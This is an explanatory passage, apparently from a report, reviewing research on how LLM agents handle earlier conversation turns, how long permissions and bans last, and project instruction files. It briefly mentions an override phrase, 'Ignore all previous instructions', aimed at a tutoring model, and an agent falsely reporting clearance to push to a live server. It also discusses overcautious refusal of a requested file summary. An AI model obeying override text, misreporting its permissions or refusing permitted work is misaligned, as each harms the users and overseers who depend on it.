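Even with the whole dialogue in the context window, none of the five models answered more than half of the questions correctly in every category. They often merged what the two speakers had said, and they had trouble with references that took several steps to resolve. To find "the sofa in the room next to the bathroom", for example, a model has to connect a room, its position and its furniture, which the speakers may have mentioned at different times.

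Mohapatra and colleagues then replaced the full dialogue with shorter records. One was a summary. Another method divided the dialogue into overlapping pieces of seven utterances and retrieved the three that best matched the question, either by meaning or by keywords. The last built a structured record of objects, their relations and who mentioned them, which the model could search in steps. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four question types and with another model judging the answers:

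| What the model received | Meeting dialogues | Picture dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| Summary | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| Pieces retrieved by meaning | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| Pieces retrieved by keywords | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Structured record | 30.5% | 16.5% |

The full dialogue was best on average, but in the meeting dialogues, the structured record did slightly better on questions about time, and both kinds of retrieval did better on questions about implied information. In the picture dialogues, the structured record often merged the two speakers' pictures into one.

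All five were small open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The dialogues also fitted in the context window, so the experiment simulated a long history by withholding text. The comparison between records is more informative, since every row in the table uses the same model. It suggests that a record can preserve individual facts and still lose the links needed to follow a reference.

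The models struggled partly because they made poor use of information they already had. Adding worked examples to the prompt, along with advice to distinguish between the speakers, raised Llama's average with the full dialogue from 32% to 49%. Training on about 600 artificial questions had a similar effect. Training the model to write better records did not work, because it was rewarded only for a correct final answer. That answer also depended on later steps, so the reward did not reliably show whether a record was good.

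## How earlier turns complete a new message

People leave things out of a message in several ways, and language models handle some of them better than others. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on WildToolBench, a set of 256 short dialogues. In each one, a user gives an assistant four tasks in a row, many of which need a tool such as a weather service. From the second task on, the user relies on something that came up earlier. Yu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dependence:

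| Kind | What the message lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial information | A detail that an earlier message contains | "How about Shanghai?" after a question about today's weather in Beijing |
| Reference by pronoun or ellipsis | The name of the thing it is about | "Book the second one" after a list of flights |
| Long-range dependency | A detail from more than two turns back | "Use the dates I gave you at the start" |

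The Shanghai example comes from the benchmark, and the other two are invented. In the billing session, "same for refunds" refers to the work just before it. "Then push" depends on a permission given 27 turns earlier, which names the server.

Long-range dependencies were the hardest of the three kinds. No model got more than 50% of these tasks right, and most scored between 30% and 45%. By comparison, GLM-4.5 scored about 58% on references.

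Accuracy also fell over the course of a dialogue. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the best model overall, solved 78% of first tasks, 64% of second, 52% of third and 50% of fourth. Unlike first tasks, later ones can depend on earlier turns, so the growing length of the dialogue may not be the reason for the drop.

No model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the dialogues. This low rate is roughly what independent errors on each task would produce. For Gemini 2.0 Thinking, multiplying the success rates on the four tasks (0.78 × 0.64 × 0.52 × 0.50) gives about 13%, and the model completed all four in 14% of the dialogues.

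A model can give a wrong answer on this benchmark without misunderstanding the user. Yu and colleagues checked tool calls against reference solutions, and almost a third of GPT-5's errors were redundant calls. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the ranking of the three kinds is a better guide to current agents than the scores are.

### Interpretation as inference

To fill in a missing detail, an agent has to infer what the user probably meant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with earlier expectations, describes this inference:

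P(reading | message, context) ∝ P(message | reading) × P(reading | context)

The left side is the probability that the user meant a particular thing, given the message and everything before it. The first factor on the right is the probability that a user who meant that would write those words. The second factor, called the prior, is how likely that meaning was before the message arrived. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing the product for each meaning by the sum of the products for all possible meanings gives its probability.

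Suppose "then push" could mean the test server or the live server, and the developer would write it half the time in either case, so the wording favours neither. Taking into account the permission from turn 31, the agent might assign a prior of 0.9 to the test server and 0.1 to the live server. Without that permission, it would assign 0.5 to each.

| | Test server | Live server | Probability of test server |
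|---|---|---|---|
| With turn 31 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 90% |
| Without turn 31 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 = 50% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the whole difference comes from the earlier turn. Whether 90% is enough to act on depends on how serious a wrong reading would be.

Clear wording can outweigh the prior. If the developer writes "then push it live", the words might have a probability of 0.8 under the live reading and 0.02 under the test reading. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for live and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for test, so the live server is about 82% likely despite turn 31.

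The formula leaves out that speakers choose their words according to what they think the listener already knows. A developer who remembers approving only the test server would probably name the live server if they now wanted that one. Suppose that when such a developer means the live server, they say just "then push" only a tenth of the time. The products become 0.45 and 0.01, and the test server is about 98% likely. This extra confidence is justified only if turn 31 is still common ground. If the developer has forgotten it, their not naming a server is much weaker evidence that they mean the test server.

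### How often earlier turns change the answer

In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how much context matters in real conversations by keeping the user's last message fixed and changing what came before it. The sample had 180 English conversations, half from a private commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public dataset. All had at least two user messages, and 54 had seven or more.

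GPT-5.4 mini answered each final message three times: once with the full conversation, once with no earlier turns, and once with a summary of those turns in at most 160 words. The model that wrote the summary was not given the final message, so it could not select the details needed to answer it. Compaction has the same difficulty, because the harness summarises a session before the next instruction arrives.

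A second model, GPT-5.5, compared the answers without knowing which condition each came from. It counted a difference as material only if it could change what the user does. Examples are a different recommendation, a broken constraint, or a clarifying question in place of an answer. Differences in tone or detail did not count. It also rated how well each answer satisfied the request, from 0 to 4.

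| What the model received | Answers materially different from those with the full conversation | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | (comparison) | 3.80 |
| Final message alone | 44.7% | 3.31 |
| Final message and summary | 30.8% | 3.78 |

Without the earlier turns, 68.5% of answers changed in the commercial conversations and 35.4% in PRISM. These figures are weighted to match the sizes of the two collections, which differed considerably. Even among the 59 conversations whose final message looked least dependent on earlier turns, 31% of the answers changed.

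The summary almost closed the gap in satisfaction, but nearly a third of the answers were still materially different. Tannenbaum gives a constructed example in which a user shopping for a laptop sets a budget, asks for Linux support, rejects one of the options and finally asks, "Which is better?" A summary might keep the budget and the Linux requirement but lose who proposed each laptop and how the user reacted. The model could then recommend a different but still reasonable laptop. That may not matter much in a chat, but equal average satisfaction is less reassuring for an agent, since a different choice can mean acting on a different server or file.

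The experiment used a model as the judge, and nobody compared its verdicts with those of people. The judge did reach the same main verdict in 91.7% of 48 cases repeated with the answers in a new order. The experiment tested only one answer model, a small one with its reasoning turned off.

Tannenbaum also collected only one answer per conversation in each condition. Models often give different answers to the same input, and Tannenbaum did not run the full conversation twice to measure this, so random variation may account for some of the 44.7% and some of the 30.8%. The 13.9-point difference (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 24.1) is better evidence that the summary restored useful context, because random variation should affect both figures.

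### Failure with every word still in view

A model that keeps all the earlier turns may still combine them incorrectly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instruction either in one message or in pieces over several turns.

In one of their arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to collect 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his rate, the target and the rate of melting. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose whichever piece of information best fitted the conversation, for instance one that answered a question. The model under test could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer at any point.

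The experiment used 600 instructions from six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations. Splitting an instruction lowered performance by 39% on average.

The new wording was not the main cause, since the models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message. Extra attempts did not lower their scores either. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper that each conversation received the score of its best answer, so the split version gave a model more chances to succeed.

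Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had become less able or only less consistent. Suppose a model's average on ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. It might now solve six of them every time and the other four never. Or it might still be able to solve nine, but succeed in only about two runs out of three. To tell these cases apart, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures from the ten runs on each instruction:

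- *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the scores, which shows how well the model does when things go well.
- *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which shows how far apart good and bad runs are.

When instructions were split across turns, the models' aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but success depended heavily on how the conversation went.

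Making the models less random did not make them reliable when the instruction was split. At temperature 0, the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with the full instruction and about 30 with the split one. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Early guesses that the model keeps building on

In the snowball problem, an early reply can lead to a later error. A model that knows the hourly rate and the target but not the melting may answer 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, leaving a net gain of 12 an hour, so the correct answer is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. A model that starts again from the facts should get this right, but one that adjusts its earlier answer may keep part of the mistake.

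Results from Laban and colleagues fit this explanation. In the Python and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they gave it in the last fifth. This comparison is not conclusive, because the conversations with early answers may also have involved harder problems. Correct programs written over several turns were also 27% longer on average than correct programs written from the full instruction, which suggests that they kept material from earlier attempts.

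Better evidence comes from repeating the user's messages. In one version, the user restated every piece in a final message. In another, each new message also repeated all the earlier pieces. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | All pieces in one message | Split over turns | Split, then restated at the end | Restated at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
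| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

Repetition improved performance, but not to the level of a single message. When the last message restated everything the model needed, GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same pieces without an earlier conversation, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. The main remaining explanation is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. In the formula, a wrong answer becomes part of the context and raises the prior of readings that agree with it.

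This kind of failure is most likely when a new detail changes the whole solution. Laban and colleagues also split a translation task across turns, with two new sentences in each, and found no meaningful decline in the two models they tested. Performance should therefore decline less in an agent session of separate small jobs than in one where the developer reveals late in the work that refunds must also support a second currency.

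Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. The new conversation then starts without the earlier wrong answers. But Tannenbaum's results show that a short summary can change which answer the model gives, so the user should check the summary before starting again.

### Results for newer models

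Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspects that losses with real users are larger, because the simulated users never changed their minds.

Training can reduce the problem considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on instructions split across turns from 44.7% to 71.7%. The method trained the model to hold back while information was missing and, on the final turn, to respond as it would if it had received the whole instruction at once. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, older model, so the result doesn't show how well current agents do, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from how developers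 train models and can be avoided.

### Whether an agent's earlier replies help or harm

If a model's wrong answers mislead it later, removing its replies from the context might help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on real chatbot conversations. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer messages from the middle of these conversations, and varied how much of the history the models saw. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one the same model gave with the full history.

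| History the model received | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the most recent exchange | Often as good |
| All user messages but no replies | Slightly lower quality, about equally on topic |
| None | Much worse |

Keeping the model's full earlier replies in the context sometimes made its new answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a different method. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code when its previous reply was left out of the context. Huang and colleagues call this problem context pollution.

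Yu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in WildToolBench. A model that had just used a tool tended to use one again, even when the next message called for an ordinary answer or a question. Accuracy fell as users switched more often between kinds of request, by as much as 30%.

Huang and colleagues' results partly reflect how often people change the subject or write complete requests. They estimate that 36.4% of the messages were self-contained, and for those the amount of history the model has hardly matters. Other messages depend on the exact contents of an earlier reply. One user asked for citations and then complained, "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the list the model gave.

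These findings are compatible with Tannenbaum's. In both studies, answers based on summaries were about as good on average as those based on the full conversation. Tannenbaum also asked whether the two kinds of answer would lead the user to do the same thing, and often they would not. Huang and colleagues kept the user's own messages in full and shortened only the replies, which is a milder change.

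Agent sessions probably depend more on earlier replies than these chats do, because the replies contain plans, questions and reports of work that the user refers to later. If the developer had written only "yes" at turn 31, the permission would be meaningless without the agent's question. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether the earlier replies are needed for each new message, rather than deleting them all.

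### Fading instructions and timed reminders

The conversations in Laban and colleagues' experiments were mostly short, so length cannot explain why the models got lost. Length may cause a separate problem in agent sessions, where tool output piles up between the user's messages. Drawing on experience with OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, Bui (2026) reports in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* that tool output often takes up 70% to 80% of the available context.

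In Bui's main example, the system prompt tells an agent to run the tests after every edit. The agent stops doing so after 20 tool calls, although the instruction is still in the context window. Other agents declared a job finished with half the to-do list left, or gave up after an editing error despite instructions to reread the file and retry. Bui observed such failures consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. Such sessions are not long by current standards, since at SWE-chat's average of nine tool calls per prompt, an agent would pass 15 during its second prompt.

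Bui attributes the failures to the position of the system prompt. It stays at the beginning while the conversation grows, and the model gives more weight to recent text. This is plausible, but Bui did not test it against other explanations, such as the model copying its own recent behaviour after skipping the tests a few times.

OpenDev's remedy is to repeat an instruction just before the agent needs it. After each round of tool use, the harness checks for eight conditions, including a failed tool call that the agent has not retried, five or more file reads in a row, and an attempt to finish with items still on the to-do list. If any of these conditions holds, the harness adds a short reminder just before the next call to the model. For an unfinished list, the reminder includes the remaining items.

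Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would use up space on rules that are irrelevant at that point. Early versions of OpenDev sent some reminders after every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them. The harness now reminds the agent of unfinished items at most twice and of an error at most three times, then lets it continue.

Bui reports that the reminders fixed each of these failures, but gives no controlled comparison or compliance figures. The experiments with repeated user messages offer some independent support, since GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3 when every turn restated the earlier ones. But those repetitions were not timed to a particular decision, so they do not show that timing adds any benefit.

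None of OpenDev's eight checks would protect the live database in the billing session. They cover failures that the harness's developers expected, but a user imposed the ban during the work, at turn 3. A harness could record the ban as a rule and repeat it whenever the agent is about to open a database connection. A person or model would first have to recognise that the sentence at turn 3 was a standing rule, not a remark about one test.

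The reminders also complicate the record of who said what. OpenDev inserts them with the user role because Bui found that the model followed them more often than reminders with the system role. The model therefore receives a message that looks as if the user had just written it. If the agent then replies, "As you asked, I've finished the remaining two items", it treats a request the user never made as common ground.

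## How long earlier instructions and permissions stay in force

A harness can repeat the ban on the live database at the right moment only if it treats the ban as still in force. Some of what a user says early in a session lapses once the agent has acted on it, and some holds until the user takes it back.

### Side constraints

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term side constraint for a user's requirement or preference that governs how an agent carries out a task and continues to apply to later actions in the session. Without it, the goal would be the same, but the agent could reach it in ways the user doesn't want. A side constraint lasts until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope (the range of tasks, times and actions it covers) ends.

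In one example, a user asks the agent to email Sarah about running late, but to show the draft "before sending anything from now on". The goal of telling Sarah ends when the email is sent. The requirement to show drafts also applies to the next email, whoever it is for.

Wang and colleagues sort side constraints into five categories:

| Category | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but never send them |
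| Information | What the agent may reveal or pass to a tool | Never include the user's name in a reply or tool call |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several equally valid options the agent picks | Give measurements in metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

The ban on the live database is an action constraint. Such constraints are not always this easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues instruct a small model to collect them from users' messages by checking whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. "Never use the live database" would still apply, but "use the copy for this test" would not. The model keeps only clear cases, so it would leave out "keep the old names", which might or might not still apply. A user can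 remove the doubt by stating the scope, for example with "for the rest of this session".

### Goals, prohibitions, permissions and preferences

How long an earlier turn matters depends on what it left behind.

| What the turn leaves | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Change how we round charges" | The agent achieves it, or the user drops it |
| Prohibition | "Never use the live database" | The user lifts it, its scope ends, or a condition built into it comes true |
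| Permission | "Yes, push it to the test server" | The agent uses it, the user withdraws it, or the situation behind it changes |
| Preference | "I like short functions" | The user states a different one |

A prohibition stays in force no matter how many times the agent obeys it. If the agent has avoided the live database in 50 test runs, the ban still applies to the next one. A permission for a single act ends once the agent has performed the act, but a standing permission lasts longer. For example, "Don't ask me to confirm before running commands", one of the action constraints from Wang and colleagues, covers every command until the user withdraws it.

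When a user asks for something that conflicts with an earlier preference, the request overrides the preference for that task only. If a developer who likes short functions asks for one long script, the agent should write the script and go back to short functions afterwards.

### Permission as a moving boundary

David Lewis, the philosopher behind Clark's conditions for common ground, analysed permission in two 1979 papers, *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* and *A problem about permission*. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* compares a conversation to a baseball game. Lewis counts the inning, balls, strikes and outs as part of the baseball score, along with the runs, and this score determines what the players may correctly do next. The score of a conversation includes what the participants presuppose, which cat "the cat" currently refers to, and a boundary between what someone may and may not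 do.

In Lewis's example, a master's statements set the boundary of what a slave is permitted to do. The boundary moves inward when the master forbids something and outward when the master allows something. If the master's statement would otherwise be false, the boundary moves to make it true. Lewis calls this a rule of accommodation. Baseball has no such rule, so if a batter walks to first base after three balls, the count is still three.

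Only the master can move the boundary in this way. The slave can describe it, but may be wrong. So an agent that writes "I'm cleared to push to the live server" is reporting a permission, which doesn't create one. Presuppositions are different, because they can enter the score when nobody objects. If a developer skims past the agent's sentence, both may come to take the clearance for granted, but the developer still hasn't given it.

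For commands, Lewis can specify exactly how the boundary moves. Let P be the set of all courses of events that are permissible so far, and let [φ] be the set of those in which some statement φ is true. After a command that φ, the permissible set is

P ∩ [φ],

which contains only the courses of events that belong to both sets. When the developer bans the live database, the agent loses every course of action that uses it, and no others.

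A permission enlarges P by only part of [φ], and Lewis's problem is to say which part. He shows that adding all of [φ], so that the new set P ∪ [φ] contains everything in either set, allows too much. Suppose the slave has orders to carry rocks every day and to leave the master's wine alone. On Thursday the master says that the slave may do no work tomorrow. The new set would then include every course of events without work on Friday, even those in which the slave also takes Saturday off or spends Friday drinking the wine. The master has presumably permitted neither.

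### Five answers that Lewis finds wanting

*A problem about permission* considers five rules for what a permission adds.

| Proposed rule | Lewis's objection |
|---|---|
| Add as little as possible | The least would be a single way of spending Friday, but a real holiday leaves some choice |
| Add what most resembles the conduct already allowed | Lifting weights may be the closest thing to carrying rocks, but the slave may spend the holiday in other ways |
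| Add what was closest to being allowed before | This requires a ranking of forbidden acts, and it is unclear how each new order changes the ranking |
| Add what serves the master's purposes | A slave who knows the purposes needs no orders, and one who doesn't know them can't apply the rule |
| List the orders and strike out the one that conflicts with the permission | The result depends on how the list divides up the orders |

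The objection about lists matters for any harness that stores a user's instructions as separate entries. If the slave's list has one entry for each day, the holiday removes only Friday's. If the entries are "carry rocks every morning" and "carry rocks every afternoon", both conflict with the holiday, and removing them frees the slave on Saturday too. Likewise, if a harness stores "no pushing without approval" as one entry and deletes it when the developer approves a push to the test server, the list no longer forbids unapproved pushes to the live server. Separate entries for the two servers would avoid this.

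Lewis's objection about purposes is weaker for agents. He admits that the rule could work if the slave knew enough about the master's purposes but not too much, but he finds it hard to believe that the game depends on such a delicate balance. Agents are often in roughly that position. An agent can work out that a developer who tests on a copy of the database does not want untested code to reach customers, without knowing whether the refund work should be released today.

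Sometimes there may be no right answer about whether an earlier instruction still applies. Lewis gives an example from Thomas Cornides. Someone has orders to play only after doing homework, and to watch television only if they play. They then get permission to watch television and skip the homework. It is unclear whether they may do so without playing, and Lewis thinks it might remain unclear even to someone who knew everything relevant about the people and their reasons. An agent given instructions like these has to ask whether the earlier order still applies.

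### What the approval at turn 31 covers

The approval at turn 31 was for one finished version, so it does not by itself cover the refund code that the agent writes at turn 58. If the message at turn 58 was only "same for refunds", the agent should make the change and stop.

However, turn 58 also contains a new instruction, "then push". Lewis suggests that in his game, a command to do something forbidden could also tacitly permit it. On that reading, turn 58 itself authorises the agent to push the refund code, and turn 31 only helps to identify the server.

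Neither turn permits the agent to use the live server. Under the rule of accommodation, the limits on what the agent may do change only when the user's words require it. Turn 31 names the test server, and the agent can fully carry out "then push" by pushing there.

Permission to push to the test server also covers smaller acts that are an ordinary part of pushing, which may include restarting the server. It does not cover wiping the server's data so that the refund code will run, especially if colleagues are using the same data.

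### Narrow permissions and durable prohibitions

When it is unclear what an earlier message covers, there is an argument for reading permissions narrowly and treating prohibitions as still in force. An agent that wrongly keeps a prohibition causes a delay, which the developer can end by lifting the ban in a single sentence. But if the agent wrongly extends its approval to the live server, it might charge thousands of customers the wrong amount, and no later message can undo that.

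However, an agent that stops for approval at midnight may lose eight hours of work waiting for a reply. Frequent requests also make each approval less meaningful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. OpenAI gives no measurements to support this, but if the warning is right, an agent that reads every permission as narrowly as possible weakens the protection it is trying to provide, because users who have approved thirty trivial requests may approve an important one without checking it.

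A prohibition can also block work that the user has plainly requested. In one test item from Wang and colleagues, the user tells the agent not to open any file in a confidential folder, and later asks for a summary of a file in that folder. The test counts declining as correct. This is a convenient way to check whether an agent still has the instruction, but declining is a poor model of good behaviour because the user who wants the summary also imposed the ban. Lewis's tacit permission gives a better result, in which the request allows the agent to open that one file and the ban still covers the rest of the folder. If the user may have forgotten the ban, a short question protects them as well as a refusal would.

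The harm from extending a permission varies as well. If the agent pushes to the test server a second time without asking, the developer can probably reverse it in a minute. Stopping early can be worse. If a developer approves converting a database to a new format and the agent decides that the approval covered only the first table, the database is left partly converted. The risk of permanent harm is a reason to read a permission narrowly only when the additional act is hard to undo.

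Users can't lift a ban they have forgotten unless the agent mentions it when it affects the result. Stored lists of constraints also need a way to drop entries. The model that Wang and colleagues use to collect constraints adds new ones and skips duplicates, but they don't describe a step for removing one the user has revoked.

The argument also requires the agent to tell the two kinds of instruction apart, and grammar is an unreliable way to do that. "Don't ask me to confirm before running commands" is worded as a prohibition, but it lets the agent do more on its own. Treating it as durable would give the agent more freedom, which is the opposite of what the argument is meant to do. In the test from Wang and colleagues, a user who has given this instruction asks the agent to delete all the log files in a folder, and deleting them immediately counts as correct. That seems reasonable for a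 direct request about log files, but the same instruction would only weakly justify deleting a table of customer records two hours later because the agent thought the table was unused.

### OpenAI's rules on earlier and later instructions

The *Model Spec* has rules for most of these cases. OpenAI updated the October 2025 version in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rules on instructions or approvals, although both updates included unspecified small edits. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

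Instructions rank by source, as they do in Codex, so those of a company that builds a product on the model outweigh the user's. Between instructions of the same rank, a later message supersedes an earlier one if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When the model can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, it should assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible, considering cues such as the time between messages. Tool outputs and the model's own messages have no authority by default, so a log line such as "approved for release" does not lift a ban.

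OpenAI wants the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording when the user has not stated a standard. But the model must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user describes a conflict with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. In the billing session, the agent can assume that the developer wants existing tests to keep passing, but this assumption does not justify redesigning the login page.

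For approvals, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. It covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for flights, a hotel and transport for a trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists what it thinks the user is authorising, including a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to finish the bookings. The model must stay within the agreed scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new one.

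This is a practical answer to Lewis's problem. The model can write down its interpretation of a permission and let the user correct it, so it doesn't have to work out everything the permission includes. But the method suits the start of a large task better than the middle of a session. The "yes" at turn 31 came with no list and no time limit, and a developer who had to review a list for every push would soon stop reading the lists.

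OpenAI's rules strictly limit how far a model can extend a permission, but a user can lift their own earlier ban in a later message as easily as they can impose a new one. The main safeguard is that if the user seems to have mistyped or misremembered something, the model should lean towards asking before it takes any potentially damaging action.

### A game and a release

Suppose a student writes, "Quiz me on French verbs, and don't tell me the answer even if I beg." Ten turns later, the student writes, "Please, just tell me." Both messages come from the user, and the later one contradicts the earlier, so a literal reading of OpenAI's rule favours giving the answer. But the student foresaw this plea and said how to handle it. In Lewis's terms, the first message set the score, which determines how the agent should interpret the second. OpenAI's emphasis on intent also supports withholding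 the answer.

The *Model Spec* has a similar example in which the company behind a tutoring app forbids full solutions. When a student writes, "Ignore all previous instructions", the tutor continues to give hints because the company's instructions outrank the student's. Rank can't settle the French quiz, where the student set the rule and can end it. "Stop the quiz, I need this for an email" is not part of the game, so the agent should answer.

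Suppose a developer says "don't push until I say" and later writes "ship it". These messages are consistent, because the developer banned pushing only until they gave permission, and "ship it" gives that permission. An agent that still refused to push would be treating a temporary ban as permanent.

The scope of "ship it" is less clear. It covers the version they have been discussing. The agent can briefly ask whether "until I say" meant once or every time, which determines whether the next version needs a new go-ahead. The choice of server is riskier, because a mistaken release could be impossible to undo. Programmers often use "ship" for a release to customers, so the phrase suggests the live server even if the session has involved only the test server. The agent should name the server it has in mind and wait for an answer.

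## Project files as shared context

A developer who wants a rule to hold in every session can write it into the project file. The ban on the live database at turn 3 applied to one conversation, but if it were written in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, it would reach every agent that works on the billing code, including those that colleagues start next month.

### What the files contain

The AGENTS.md website describes the file as a "README for agents", after the README files that introduce a project to people. The site's sample file lists commands for installing and testing the project, then style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format.

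*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, classifies an average of 52.6% of a project's statements as rules, 29.8% as descriptions, and 17.6% as references, such as commands and pointers. In 74.4% of projects, at least one rule concerns code conventions. At least one rule covers building and delivering the software in 72.6% of projects, and how the agent should work in 67.3%.

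Rules and descriptions can look alike. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, contrast "Run the tests before you commit" with "We use print for progress messages". The first is a rule, which an agent can obey or break but which can't be false. The second describes the code, so it becomes false if the code changes. "All amounts are in cents", from the billing project's file, is also worded as a description, although developers may intend it as a rule for new code.

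### How agents load the files

Claude Code and Codex both load general instructions before specific ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the organisation's policy first, then the user's personal file for all projects, the project file, and the user's private preferences for that project. It joins these texts, so later ones do not replace earlier ones. It loads an instruction file in a subfolder only when the agent reads something in that folder. A rule stored in a refunds folder would therefore be missing from the context window while the agent worked on charges.

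According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads the user's global instruction file first, then the files in each folder from the top of the project down to the folder where the user started Codex. Later files take precedence. Codex stops adding files when the total reaches 32 kilobytes, so the files it leaves out are the most specific ones, which come last.

Claude Code rereads the main project file from disk after compaction, so rules in that file survive better than instructions typed in the conversation. It reloads a subfolder's project file when it next reads something in that folder.

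Even so, loading a rule does not enforce it. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration". A developer who needs to keep the agent out of the live database should block access in the settings or with a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

### Whether the user shares the file

A project file resembles Clark's communal common ground, the knowledge that members of a community can expect each other to have. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes an agent as a newcomer at the start of every session. Human newcomers learn how a system fits together over weeks of reading code and talking to colleagues, but an agent has to get much of this from a file.

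Working on a project is weaker evidence of shared knowledge than being an ophthalmologist is in Clark's example, because people can work on a project without reading its AGENTS.md. A colleague may have written the file years ago, or Claude Code may have generated it from the code, in which case perhaps no person has read all of it. If the user hasn't read the file, it is like the 3,000-line log that only the agent had read.

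The agent should still follow the file, because the team put it there for every agent on the project. But it shouldn't assume that the user has the file in mind when writing a request. Suppose the file uses "staging" for a server where customers try out new features. If a developer who joined last week writes "put it on staging", they may mean an internal test server, the usual meaning elsewhere.

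When a rule in the file affects the result, the agent should name the file as the rule's source. A user who has never opened the file would learn about the rule from "I stored refunds in cents because CLAUDE.md requires it," whereas "as you asked" would be false. By contrast, a user probably wrote their own personal file, though they may since have forgotten what it contains.

### Whether project files help

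Project files have had little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Of the tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, an established set drawn from popular Python projects. None of those projects had a project file, so the agents generated one for each. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied their own files. An agent succeeded if its code passed the tests.

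| Project file | Tasks | Success compared with no file | Cost compared with no file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by an agent | 12 lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Supplied by developers | 12 lesser-known projects | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of these differences in success is statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

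Costs rose because agents followed the files, running more tests and reading more of the project. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Most of the files contained overviews of the project's folders, but these did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

This design may understate how useful a project file is. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which left less for the file to add. Tests also don't usually check whether new code follows a team's naming rules, so a file of conventions could get an agent to follow them without raising its score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend such files for unusual practices that the project's other documents don't cover.

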